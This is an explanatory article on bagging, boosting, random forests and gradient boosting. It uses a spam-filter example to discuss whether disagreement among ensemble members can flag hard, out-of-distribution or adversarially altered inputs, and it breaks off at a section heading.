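# Bagging, boosting and ensemble disagreement as a warning of suspicious inputs

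## What are bagging, boosting and ensemble disagreement?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models that make one joint prediction. Bagging and boosting are the two best-known ways to build one. Bagging trains each model independently on a random resample of the same data and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting trains the models one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their weighted votes. Both methods usually predict more accurately than a single model. Unlike a single model, an ensemble also has members whose predictions can be compared, and its disagreement on an input is how much those predictions differ. Researchers have tried to use disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar or that someone has deliberately altered it to cause an error.

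### Classifiers, trees and their errors

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input based on features, which are measurements of the input. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from a training set, a collection of examples with known labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, illustrates many methods with a spam filter. Its data set contains 4,601 emails, each labeled spam or genuine and described by 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words and punctuation marks. Some features differ greatly between the two classes. The word "george" makes up 1.27% of an average genuine email and almost none of an average spam message, while exclamation marks are almost five times as frequent in spam.

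A decision tree classifies an email by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, until it reaches a labelled end point, or leaf. To grow a tree, the algorithm finds the test that best separates spam from genuine mail, uses it to split the training set in two, and repeats the process on each part. The tree that Hastie and colleagues grew has 17 leaves. Its top test is whether dollar signs make up more than 0.0555% of the characters (about one in 1,800). For emails above that limit, the tree then checks how often "hp", the initials of the recipients' company, appears. If "hp" is frequent, the email is probably company business, and the tree labels it genuine. If not, the tree labels the email spam if it has long runs of capital letters.

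A tree with a single test is called a stump. On 1,536 emails not used in training, a stump using the dollar-sign test mislabels about 21%, compared with 9.3% for the full tree and 39% for a filter that lets everything through. These percentages are test errors. The error on the training set tends to be lower and is a worse guide to future performance, because the algorithm chose its tests to suit those emails. In a course exercise on the same data from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a tree mislabelled 8.0% of its 3,000 training emails and 9.2% of the remaining 1,601.

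Ensembles address two sources of test error, variance and bias. Suppose we collected many training sets of the same size from the same stream of email and trained a classifier on each. Variance is how much their predictions for a given email would differ from one another. Bias is how far their average prediction would be from the truth because the model is too simple to express it. Stumps have high bias because no stump can combine the dollar sign with "hp", however much data it is trained on. Large trees have high variance. Hastie and colleagues point out that a small change in the data often leads to a very different series of splits, since a change at the top affects every split below it.

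Dietterich (2002), in *Ensemble Learning*, explains why combining models helps reduce both variance and bias. When data are scarce, many different classifiers fit the training set equally well, and an algorithm that must output just one of them may choose poorly. A vote among them reduces that risk and the variance it causes. A weighted sum of simple models, such as stumps, can reduce bias because it can represent patterns that none of the models can represent alone.

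### A spam filter made of several trees

A spam filter built by bagging might contain five large trees that decide by majority vote. Each tree is trained on a different random resample of the training emails, so the trees differ in their tests and make somewhat different mistakes. If each tree were wrong on 9.3% of emails and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In *Random Forests*, a chapter of the same textbook, however, bagging has a test error of 5.4% on the spam data, even with far more than five trees. That is a large improvement over one tree, but the trees still share many mistakes because they learned from overlapping sets of emails. A unanimous vote from five trees is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent classifiers would be.

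Boosting might start from the dollar-sign stump, which lets through all spam that does not mention money. The algorithm gives the mislabelled emails more weight and fits another stump to the reweighted data, which might test for the word "remove". That word would be a sensible choice because, among the test emails with few dollar signs, about nine in ten of the 112 that used it more than very rarely were spam. A third stump might test for exclamation marks. To combine the stumps, the filter counts a vote for spam as +1 and a vote for genuine as −1, multiplies each vote by its stump's weight, and labels the email spam if the total is positive. If the weights were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, an email with "remove" and many exclamation marks but no dollar signs would score −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2. The filter would label it spam even though the stump with the most weight voted genuine.

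In the textbook's test, boosting has an error of 4.5%, slightly lower than bagging's. In the NTNU exercise both have an error of 5.8%, so the gap between them on this data set depends on how the test is set up.

Now suppose the filter receives an odd message, a charity appeal that is full of dollar amounts and greets George by name. Three of the bagged trees vote spam and two vote genuine. The filter outputs "spam", just as it would if all five had voted spam, so anyone who sees only the label can't tell that the vote was close.

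The members of a working ensemble will disagree on some ordinary inputs, so a close vote does not mean the ensemble has malfunctioned. In *Ensemble Data Mining Methods*, Oza (2009) compares an ensemble to a committee of people, who should each be competent but should also complement one another. If they always agree, the committee is unnecessary. The stumps in a boosted filter may disagree a lot, because the algorithm fits each new stump to the mistakes of the earlier ones.

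### What a split vote may signal

The charity appeal is an ordinary hard case. Emails like it occur in the training set, but their features fit both labels. One leaf of the 17-leaf tree covers emails with a long run of capitals and few other clues, and it mislabelled 37 of the 101 test emails that reached it. Trees grown on different resamples are likely to disagree about such emails. Their disagreement means that the label is uncertain and a person should perhaps look at the message, even though nothing is wrong with the message itself.

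An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the models trained on, whether or not anyone meant harm. Suppose this English-language filter receives an email in Finnish. The email doesn't contain "remove", "george" or "hp", and if it also has no dollar signs, exclamation marks or long run of capitals, it goes down the same side of the tree at every test. After seven tests it reaches a leaf where 217 of 236 test emails were genuine. The tree therefore labels it genuine, and the leaf's record makes the label look reliable, even though a Finnish email would hardly ever contain the words the tree checks for. Other trees from the same training set would probably do the same, making the vote unanimous. Neural networks have a similar weakness, as the title of *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) states (ReLU is a common building block of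 such networks). Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the members extend what they learned in different ways, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody altered on purpose to make a model err. A spammer who has studied the 17-leaf tree could write "USD" for the dollar sign, drop the exclamation marks and the word "remove", and open with "Dear George". In a message of normal length, one mention of the name is enough to reach a leaf where all 209 test emails were genuine. If some of the other trees use clues that the spammer left in place, the vote splits and reveals the attack. If "george" is decisive in all of them, the attack transfers to them too, and the filter delivers the spam on a unanimous vote. A spammer who knows about the whole ensemble can also try to fool all the trees at once. Any claim about a defence therefore has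 to specify how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities, among other criteria.

Researchers mostly study these problems separately. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set a separate task for each kind of input in the title and left adversarial examples to another paper. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise treats uncertain predictions, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples as separate topics. This is sensible because the problems have different causes, so a detector that does well on one may do badly on another. In the spam filter example, a hard case is hard because the training set contains conflicting evidence, whereas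 the trees have almost no evidence about the Finnish email, and the spammer chooses what evidence to supply.

### How to judge a warning

The usual response to a warning is rejection, which means the system withholds its prediction and sends the input for further checks. Hastie and colleagues describe a version of this for machines that read handwritten ZIP codes, where some digits can go into a "don't know" category for people to sort by hand. Because people's time is limited, the system needs a threshold, which is the amount of disagreement that justifies a check.

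The detection rate is the share of suspicious inputs that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. The invented figures below for the five-tree filter show how the two rates rise and fall together.

| Vote among five trees | Ordinary emails (of 1,000) | Suspicious emails (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 900 | 50 |
| 4 to 1 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 to 2 | 30 | 30 |

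If the filter flags only emails on which the trees split three to two, it detects 30% of the suspicious emails, with a false alarm rate of 3%. If it also flags four-to-one splits, the detection rate rises to 50% and the false alarm rate to 10%. Raising the detection rate further would require flagging every email, because the trees were unanimous on the other half of the suspicious ones.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen suspicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. For the figures above, it is 0.71. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends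 to give suspicious inputs lower scores than ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate values from 0.7 to 0.8 as "fair" on a rough scale that they call debatable.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform disappointingly at the threshold that matters in practice. The 17-leaf tree has an AUROC of about 0.95 for detecting spam. But people mind losing a genuine email much more than seeing some spam, and when Hastie and colleagues adjusted the tree to lose almost no genuine email, it caught only about half of the spam.

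The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare suspicious inputs are, and the 2020 survey warns that it can be misleading when the two classes differ in frequency. Suppose that 100 emails in 100,000 are suspicious, and that the five-tree filter flags any email on which its trees split three to two. If it flags 30 suspicious emails and 2,997 ordinary ones, only about one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the AUROC is still 0.71.

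The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class a paper counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary images as positive, so a false positive is an odd image that the detector missed. The paper reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. In the terms used above, this is the share of suspicious inputs the detector misses when its false alarm rate is 5%, so lower is better.

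All of these measures depend on both columns of the table. A split vote is a useful warning only to the extent that ordinary inputs rarely cause one. Suspicious inputs must also rarely get a unanimous vote for agreement to be reassuring. The spam filter gives reason to doubt both conditions, since the charity appeal divided the trees and the Finnish email probably would not. Anyone using an ensemble therefore needs to find out what its members' disagreement indicates about an input and what, if anything, their agreement indicates.

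## How does bagging work, and when does it help?

Because large trees have high variance, a vote among trees grown on a hundred separate training sets would usually be more reliable than a single tree. In practice there is usually only one training set, so Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed imitating the others by resampling it. "Bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating", and the bootstrap is an older statistical technique that treats the collected data as a stand-in for the source they came from.

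### The algorithm

For a training set of n examples, bagging has four steps.

1. Draw n examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. This bootstrap resample is as large as the original set, but it contains some examples several times and others not at all.
2. Train a member on the resample with the base learner, such as a tree-growing algorithm.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are B members, with fresh draws each time.
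4. To classify a new input, output the label that gets the most votes from the B members. If the task is to predict a number, output the average.

No member depends on any other, so separate computers can train them at the same time. B doesn't need to be very large. On waveform, a simulated data set with three classes, a single tree had a test error of 29.1%. Bagging reduced the error to 21.8% with 10 resamples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100.

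Many base learners can output a probability for each label, and an ensemble can average these probabilities instead of counting votes. Breiman tried both and found almost identical error rates. But the share of votes for a label is not the probability of that label, as Ryan Tibshirani's university lecture *Bagging* (2013) shows with an example. Suppose that 75% of the emails with certain features are spam, and every tree correctly picks spam as the likelier label. The vote is then unanimous, even though a quarter of these emails are genuine.

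### The examples that a resample leaves out

Each draw misses a given email with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. That is 0.349 for n = 10, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. The spam data in the textbook by Hastie and colleagues has 3,065 training emails, so each resample would omit about 1,130 of them. A reader of Breiman's draft thought omitting about 37% of the data was an appreciable loss, so Breiman tried resamples twice as large, which omit only about 14%, and saw no improvement in accuracy.

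The omitted examples can take the place of a test set. Only the trees whose resamples omitted a training email vote on it, and the share of emails that these votes mislabel is the out-of-bag estimate of the ensemble's error. In his 2001 paper *Random Forests*, Breiman cites evidence that the estimate is as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set. The estimate tends to be too high while the ensemble is small, because only about a third of the trees vote on each email. Adding trees until well after the error has levelled off corrects this.

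Out-of-bag votes are also a sensible basis for setting a warning threshold. A fully grown tree labels nearly all of its own training emails correctly, so trees agree more about emails they trained on than about new ones. A threshold based on disagreement over the training set would therefore produce more false alarms than expected. Out-of-bag votes avoid that problem, though they are noisier than the full ensemble's votes because fewer trees vote on each email.

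### Why averaging helps

The argument for bagging is simplest when the members predict numbers. Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference, 6, equals the spread of the predictions, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, (9 + 0 + 9)/3.

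This is no coincidence. Let y be the true value, f a member's prediction and F the mean prediction. Then y − f = (y − F) + (F − f). Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears because the differences F − f add up to zero, which leaves

average squared error of the members = squared error of the mean + spread.

The spread is never negative, so the mean prediction can't have a larger squared error than the members have on average. Breiman proved this from the inequality E(Z²) ≥ (E Z)², and the lecture slides Introduction to Machine Learning express it in terms of the spread, which they call instability. The guarantee covers only the members' average error, and in the example the member that predicted 11 did as well as the ensemble.

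The equation also shows a limit of using disagreement as a warning. Calculating the spread doesn't require the true value, but the spread measures how much averaging reduces the squared error, not how much error remains. If the three members had predicted 13, 16 and 19, the spread would still be 6, but the squared error of the mean would be 36.

Breiman's proof applies to an average over fresh training sets, which bagging only approximates. Each bagged member is trained on about 63% of the distinct examples, so it tends to be slightly worse than a single model trained on all of them. Bagging helps when the gain from averaging is larger than this loss.

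### How similar members limit the gain

Suppose that each member's prediction has variance s² and that any two predictions have correlation r, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of B predictions is made up of B variances of s² each and B(B − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

rs² + (1 − r)s²/B.

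Adding members shrinks only the second term. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.37 for ten members and 0.307 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.3 however many are added. With r = 0.05, it would be about 0.06 for a hundred members. Bias doesn't change, because the average of many members trained in the same way has the same expected value as any one of them.

In the textbook chapter *Random Forests*, Hastie and colleagues warn against estimating r by comparing the members of a finished ensemble. The r in the formula describes how two members vary together when the whole training set changes. Once the training set is fixed, the resamples are independent draws from it, so the members vary independently around a common centre. Their spread reflects, on average, only (1 − r)s², the part of the variance that averaging removes. The remaining part, rs², comes from chance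 features of the training set that affect every member alike, so it stays in the ensemble's prediction and comparing the members can't reveal it.

### Votes and shared mistakes

Similar reasoning applies to votes. If three members are each right 70% of the time on a problem with two labels, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the members share every error, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

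| Three members, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 70% |
| Vote is unanimous | 37% | 100% |
| Majority is right when unanimous | 92.7% | 70% |
| Majority is right when split | 70% | no splits |

The last two rows show why independence matters for warnings as well as for accuracy. A unanimous vote is much more reliable than a split one when the members' errors are independent. But if their errors are identical, the vote is always unanimous and gives no more information than one member's prediction. Bagged trees fall between these two cases.

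Voting can also make predictions worse. Tibshirani shows that when members err independently, the majority's error rate falls towards zero as members are added if each is wrong 40% of the time, but rises towards 100% if each is wrong 60% of the time. With three members that are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for one member.

Breiman states more exactly when a vote helps. A base learner is order-correct at an input if, across models trained on many fresh training sets, the label it predicts most often for that input is also the label that such inputs most often have. In Breiman's example, 90% of the inputs with certain features belong to class 1, and the base learner predicts class 1 for them 60% of the time. A single model is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote of very many models picks class 1 almost every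 time and is right with probability 0.90, the best any classifier could do. If the base learner predicted class 1 only 40% of the time, a single model would be right with probability 0.42 and the vote with probability 0.10.

A base learner that is order-correct on most inputs can therefore be rather inaccurate and still produce a nearly optimal ensemble, though the ensemble's members may disagree a lot. In Breiman's example, the vote on one input splits 60 to 40 even though the ensemble's answer is the best possible. In Tibshirani's example, the vote is unanimous but the answer is wrong a quarter of the time.

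### Which base learners gain

Breiman tested bagging on seven data sets of moderate size. For each one he set aside a random 10% of the data for testing (for the waveform data he generated new examples instead). He grew a single tree on the rest, then grew 50 more trees on resamples and let them vote. He repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the errors. He ran a similar test on six of the data sets with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, using 100 resamples. The table shows the percentage of test examples that each method mislabelled.

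| Data set | One tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Heart | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Bagging improved the trees on every data set, including the seventh, soybean, where the error fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. The size of the improvement depended partly on how far the error could fall. No classifier can have an error below 14% on the waveform data, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error there. Breiman suspected that the improvement on the diabetes data was small because bagging's error was already close to the lowest possible. An earlier comparison of 22 methods on that data set had found no error below 22.3%.

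The heart figures probably overstate the accuracy of both methods. To balance the classes, Breiman included nine copies of each record of a patient who died. A random split would usually put copies of the same record in both the training and test sets, which makes those patients easy to classify.

On four larger data sets with fixed test sets, bagging reduced the error of trees by 19% to 77%. On one of them, a set of 20,000 distorted images of capital letters, the error fell from 12.6% to 6.4%. Bagging with 25 resamples also improved predictions of numbers, reducing the mean squared error by 21% to 46% on five data sets.

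Bagging did not improve nearest neighbour because it rarely changes that classifier's answer. If a resample includes an input's nearest neighbour, the member trained on that resample gives the same answer as the original classifier, so the majority vote can change only if at least half of the resamples omit that neighbour. Each resample omits it with probability 0.368, so with 100 resamples this happens well under 1% of the time.

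Breiman calls a base learner unstable if small changes in the training set can change its predictions a lot. Trees and neural networks are unstable, and nearest neighbour is stable. Bagging helps unstable base learners because their members differ, so averaging them reduces variance. The members of a stable base learner are nearly the same, so bagging does little except give each one less data. The mean of a sample is an extreme case. According to Hastie and colleagues, the means of two resamples have a correlation of about 0.5. Each also has about twice the variance of the original mean, so by the variance formula the average of many has about the same variance as the original mean.

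Breiman also showed that bagging can help or hurt the same base learner, depending on how stable it is. He simulated data with 30 variables and 60 examples, and fitted linear models that used the best one, two, three or more variables. With few variables, the choice was unstable because a small change in the data could bring in a different variable. Bagging usually helped in these cases, except when the unbagged method was already close to the best possible. Models that used nearly all the variables were stable because there was little left to choose, and bagging made their predictions worse.

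### Random forests and feature bagging

Correlation between members limits the gain, so the next step is to make the members less alike. In the spam data, a few features, such as dollar signs and exclamation marks, are so informative that most trees use them near the top, whichever resample they get. Feature bagging prevents this by giving each member a random subset of the features, instead of or as well as a resample of the data. Tin Kam Ho's random subspace method (1998) chooses one subset for each tree.

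A random forest, which Breiman introduced in his 2001 paper, combines bagging with random feature selection. Before each split, the algorithm draws a new random subset of the features and considers only those. The subset size is often the square root of the number of features, which gives 7 for the 57 spam features. Each feature is then available at only about one split in eight, so many trees can't use the dollar sign at their first split. A large tree will still use many features overall because the draw is new at each split. Only a fixed subset for each tree guarantees that altering a given feature leaves some trees unaffected, which matters for evasion attacks.

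On the spam data, a random forest has a test error of 4.88%, compared with 5.4% for plain bagging. Hastie and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

Restricting the features has a cost, since each tree gets worse when it can't use the best split. Breiman describes the trade-off with two quantities. Strength is the average margin, and correlation measures how far the trees are right and wrong on the same inputs. He proved that a forest's error is at most

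correlation × (1 − strength²) / strength².

In an experiment on sonar signals with 60 features, Breiman varied the number of features available at each split from 1 to 50. Strength stopped rising at about four features, while correlation kept rising. Error was lowest at around four to eight features, then slowly increased.

A more extreme experiment used simulated data with ten classes and 1,000 features, each of which carried very little information. With one random feature per split, the average tree was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 90% for guessing, but the forest was wrong only 10.7% of the time. With 25 features per split, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8%. The forest can be accurate with such weak trees because their wrong votes are scattered over nine labels while their correct votes all go to one, so the base learner is order-correct on most inputs.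 Breiman's bound is far from tight here, since it allows an error of 76% for the second forest. Heavy disagreement is normal in such a forest, so a warning would have to depend on disagreement that is unusual for that forest rather than on a split vote.

Random forests do badly when only a few features matter and the random subsets of features tried at each split usually miss them. In one simulation by Hastie and colleagues, 2 features were relevant and 150 were noise. Only 15% of splits had a relevant feature to choose from, and the forest's error was much higher than with 5 noise features.

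### What theorists have proved

For a long time the evidence for bagging consisted mostly of experiments and arguments about variance. Recent theorems instead address how many training examples a learner needs. They assume that some classifier in a class known to the learner labels every input correctly. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, written d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of filters that flag an email if its share of dollar signs is above some threshold has VC dimension 1. A suitable threshold can give any single email either label, but for any two emails, no threshold flags the one with the smaller share and passes the one with the larger share.

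The obvious method is to pick any classifier in the class that makes no mistakes on the n training examples. Such a classifier is called consistent. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n.

No method can guarantee an error rate below a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. For some classes, the extra factor of log(n/d) is unavoidable for any method that outputs a single classifier from the class. Steve Hanneke published the first method without this factor in 2016. It takes a majority vote of consistent classifiers trained on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the data.

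Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that ordinary bagging does equally well. (This kind of guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".) Bagging also needs far fewer members. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, about 315 resamples are enough, whereas Hanneke's method would use roughly 55,000 subsets.

Larsen first considers a vote over every possible resample. If the correct label beats the wrong one by more than a third of the votes, a vote over a few hundred random resamples will almost certainly have the same winner. He then proves the harder step, that ordinary inputs rarely fail this condition. It follows that, where the assumptions hold and there are enough data, at least a third of the members will disagree with the majority on only a small share of ordinary inputs. A warning based on that much disagreement would therefore rarely raise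 a false alarm.

An even smaller ensemble, with only three members, can be enough. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) divided the training data into three separate blocks, trained one consistent classifier on each and took a majority vote. They proved that this method's error, averaged over training sets, is within a constant factor of the best possible, and conjectured that the method also has the best high-probability guarantee. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (June 2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

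If the majority of the three members errs on an input, at least two of them err on it. The probability that the majority errs is therefore at most the sum, over the three possible pairs, of the probability that both members of the pair err. To complete their argument, they must show that two independently trained members rarely err together.

To see why, we can sort the inputs by how often a newly trained member gets them wrong. Inputs that half of all members get wrong must be rare. If they were common, each training block would contain plenty of them, and a classifier that got all of those right would get most similar inputs right. Inputs that only one member in a hundred gets wrong can be more common, but two independent members both get such an input wrong only one time in 10,000. Adding up all levels of difficulty gives a joint error of order d/n, without the extra logarithm.

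Independence is essential to this argument. An earlier scheme by Hans Simon also used three members, but trained them on the first block, the first two blocks and all three. Although two of its members get more data, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the scheme can't match the best guarantee in general.

These results explain less about bagging in practice than their titles suggest. The guarantee for three members has a constant of ten million, so with d = 10 and δ = 0.05 it guarantees nothing below about 130 million examples. Larsen calls the constant in his own theorem "rather ridiculous" and believes that the true one is much smaller. The assumption that the class contains a perfect classifier matters more. When it doesn't, a single best-fitting classifier already needs at most a constant factor more examples than the optimum, according to the review of earlier work in *Near-Optimal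 Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). Most real data sets are of this kind because their labels are noisy. Bagging still made the trees more accurate on all of Breiman's data sets, but worst-case theorems like these don't measure gains on particular problems.

The majority-of-three proof gives a reason to trust agreement when there are only two labels. In that case, two members that both err must choose the same label, so a limit on joint errors also limits how often they agree on a wrong label. This limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data, which excludes an email in Finnish or a message that a spammer has written to get past the filter.

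## How does boosting work?

Bagging reduces variance but does little about bias, so a vote of bagged stumps would be about as inaccurate as a single stump. Boosting can build an accurate classifier out of stumps because it reweights the training examples after each round, so that choosing the same stump again no longer helps.

### Weak and strong learners

Boosting began as the answer to a theoretical question from Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who asked whether a weak learner can always be made into a strong one. A strong learner is an algorithm that, given enough examples, outputs a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however small ε and δ are. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than chance. With two labels, guessing is wrong half of the time, so a weak learner must have an error of at most ½ − g, where the edge g can be small but not zero. Both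 kinds of learner must succeed whatever distribution the inputs come from.

A weak learner may produce a spam filter that is wrong on 45% of emails, and running it again on the same data would only produce the same filter. But a weak learner must beat chance on every distribution, including one that puts most of its weight on the emails the first filter got wrong. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that any such learner can be used to build a highly accurate one. According to Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, his was the first provable boosting algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Yoav Freund found a much more efficient method a year later, but it required the user to know in advance the learner's edge, meaning how far it beats chance. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, pointed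 out that in practice the edge is usually unknown and changes from one weighting of the data to the next. Their algorithm, AdaBoost (short for "adaptive boosting"), measures the error of each member of the ensemble as training proceeds and gives the better members more influence.

### AdaBoost

Write each label y as +1 or −1, and each member's prediction h(x) likewise. For n training examples, AdaBoost works as follows.

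1. Give every example a weight of 1/n.
2. Train a member h on the weighted examples. If the base learner can't use weights, draw a resample in which each example's chance of selection equals its weight.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that h mislabels. This total is the weighted error e.
4. Give the member a weight of a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
5. Multiply the weight of each mislabelled example by exp(a) and the weight of every other example by exp(−a). Then divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
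6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. To classify a new input, add up a × h(x) over the members and output the sign of the total.

A member with a weighted error of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, since it does no better than guessing. An error of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.42, and an error of 0.1 gives 1.10.

Suppose there are ten training examples, each with a weight of 1/10, and the first stump mislabels three of them. Then e = 0.3 and a = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42. Boosting multiplies the weight of each mislabeled example by 1.53, giving 0.153, and the weight of each correctly labeled one by 0.65, giving 0.065. The ten new weights add up to 0.917. Dividing by this total gives each mislabeled example a weight of 1/6 and each correctly labeled one a weight of 1/14.

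The three missed examples now carry half of the total weight. This happens in every round, whatever the error e was, because before the division the weights of the missed examples and those of the correctly classified examples each add up to √(e(1 − e)). The stump that AdaBoost has just trained would therefore have an error of exactly one half on the new weights, so the next stump has to be different to beat chance.

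Suppose the second stump mislabels three of the examples that the first got right. Its weighted error is 3/14, so its weight is 0.65. If a third stump mislabels only the remaining four examples, its weighted error is 2/11 and its weight is 0.75. The last column of the table shows the weighted vote for the correct label minus the weighted vote for the wrong one.

| Examples | Stump that errs | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Final score |
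|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | first | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.98 |
| 4 to 6 | second | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.53 |
| 7 to 10 | third | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.32 |

All the final scores are positive, so the ensemble labels all ten examples correctly, although its three members mislabel three, three and four of them. The members disagree on every example.

### How a small edge compounds

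Freund and Schapire proved that AdaBoost's training error is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(e(1 − e)).

To prove this, let F(x) be the weighted sum of the votes. Each round multiplies an example's weight by exp(−a y h(x)), then divides it by the total of the multiplied weights, which is 2√(e(1 − e)). Since the final weights add up to 1, the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training examples equals the product of these totals. If the ensemble mislabels an example, yF(x) is zero or negative, so exp(−yF(x)) is at least 1. The share of mislabelled examples therefore can't exceed this average.

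If e = ½ − g, the factor for one round is √(1 − 4g²), which is at most exp(−2g²). With an edge g of 0.05, each member is wrong 45% of the time and a round lowers the bound by only half a percent. But the factors multiply, so the bound is 61% after 100 rounds, 8% after 500 and 0.7% after 1,000. For the 3,065 training emails in the spam data, it falls below one email after about 1,600 rounds, so the ensemble then makes no training errors. The actual training error is often lower than the bound. For the ensemble of three stumps above, the bound is 58% and the actual error is zero.

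The guarantee depends on the weak learner keeping its edge over chance as the weights shift towards harder examples. This is sometimes impossible. For example, if two identical emails have opposite labels and each carries half of the weight, every classifier has a weighted error of one half. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) notes that in practice the members' weighted errors rise from round to round and may approach one half.

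### Gradient boosting

The average of exp(−yF(x)) in the proof is a loss, a measure of how bad the current predictions are. In 2000, Jerome Friedman and two colleagues showed that AdaBoost can be understood as reducing this exponential loss by adding one member at a time. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) credit this view with leading to new "boosting machines" that could also predict numbers and probabilities and work with other losses.

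Gradient boosting is the general method. It starts with a constant prediction, then calculates the negative gradient of the loss for each training example. This gives the direction in which the prediction should move and how steeply the loss would fall. The method fits a small tree to these values, adds the tree's output to the current prediction and repeats the process from the gradient calculation. It usually adds only a fraction of each output, such as a tenth, to limit each tree's influence.

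If the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − F)², the negative gradient is the residual, y − F, which is the amount by which the prediction is too low. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes it takes to answer an email, and four training emails, from shortest to longest, took 4, 6, 12 and 18 minutes. Each tree below is a stump that splits the emails by length and outputs the average residual on each side. For simplicity, the model adds each tree's whole output to its prediction.

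| | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | |
| Starting prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Output of tree 1 | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 | |
| New prediction | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Output of tree 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | |
| New prediction | 4 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Output of tree 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| New prediction | 5 | 5 | 13 | 17 | 4 |

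The later trees output corrections to the earlier trees' combined prediction. Tree 3 gives −1 for the longest email, which took 18 minutes, because the first two trees had overshot on average for the two longer emails. Its outputs have the opposite sign to those of tree 1 on all four emails, but this isn't a disagreement about how long the emails take, since neither tree's output is a usable estimate on its own.

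The same is true when gradient boosting is used for classification. A spam filter typically adds up the trees' outputs to get a score, then converts the score into a probability p that the email is spam. With the usual loss, the negative gradient to which each new tree is fitted is 1 − p for spam and −p for genuine mail. If 39% of the training emails are spam, the first tree is fitted to 0.61 for each spam email and −0.39 for each genuine one. Once the filter gives a spam email a probability of 0.95, the next tree's target for that email is only 0.05. A late tree may therefore output almost nothing for an email whose probability is already close to 0 or 1.

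These algorithms are built to reduce a loss, but that doesn't fully explain why AdaBoost classifies new inputs so well. Wyner and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the exponential loss constant throughout training and still performs about as well as AdaBoost on simulated data. They also cite an experiment in which AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than two other variants, one that reduced the loss very quickly and one that reduced it slowly.

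### Why test error can keep falling

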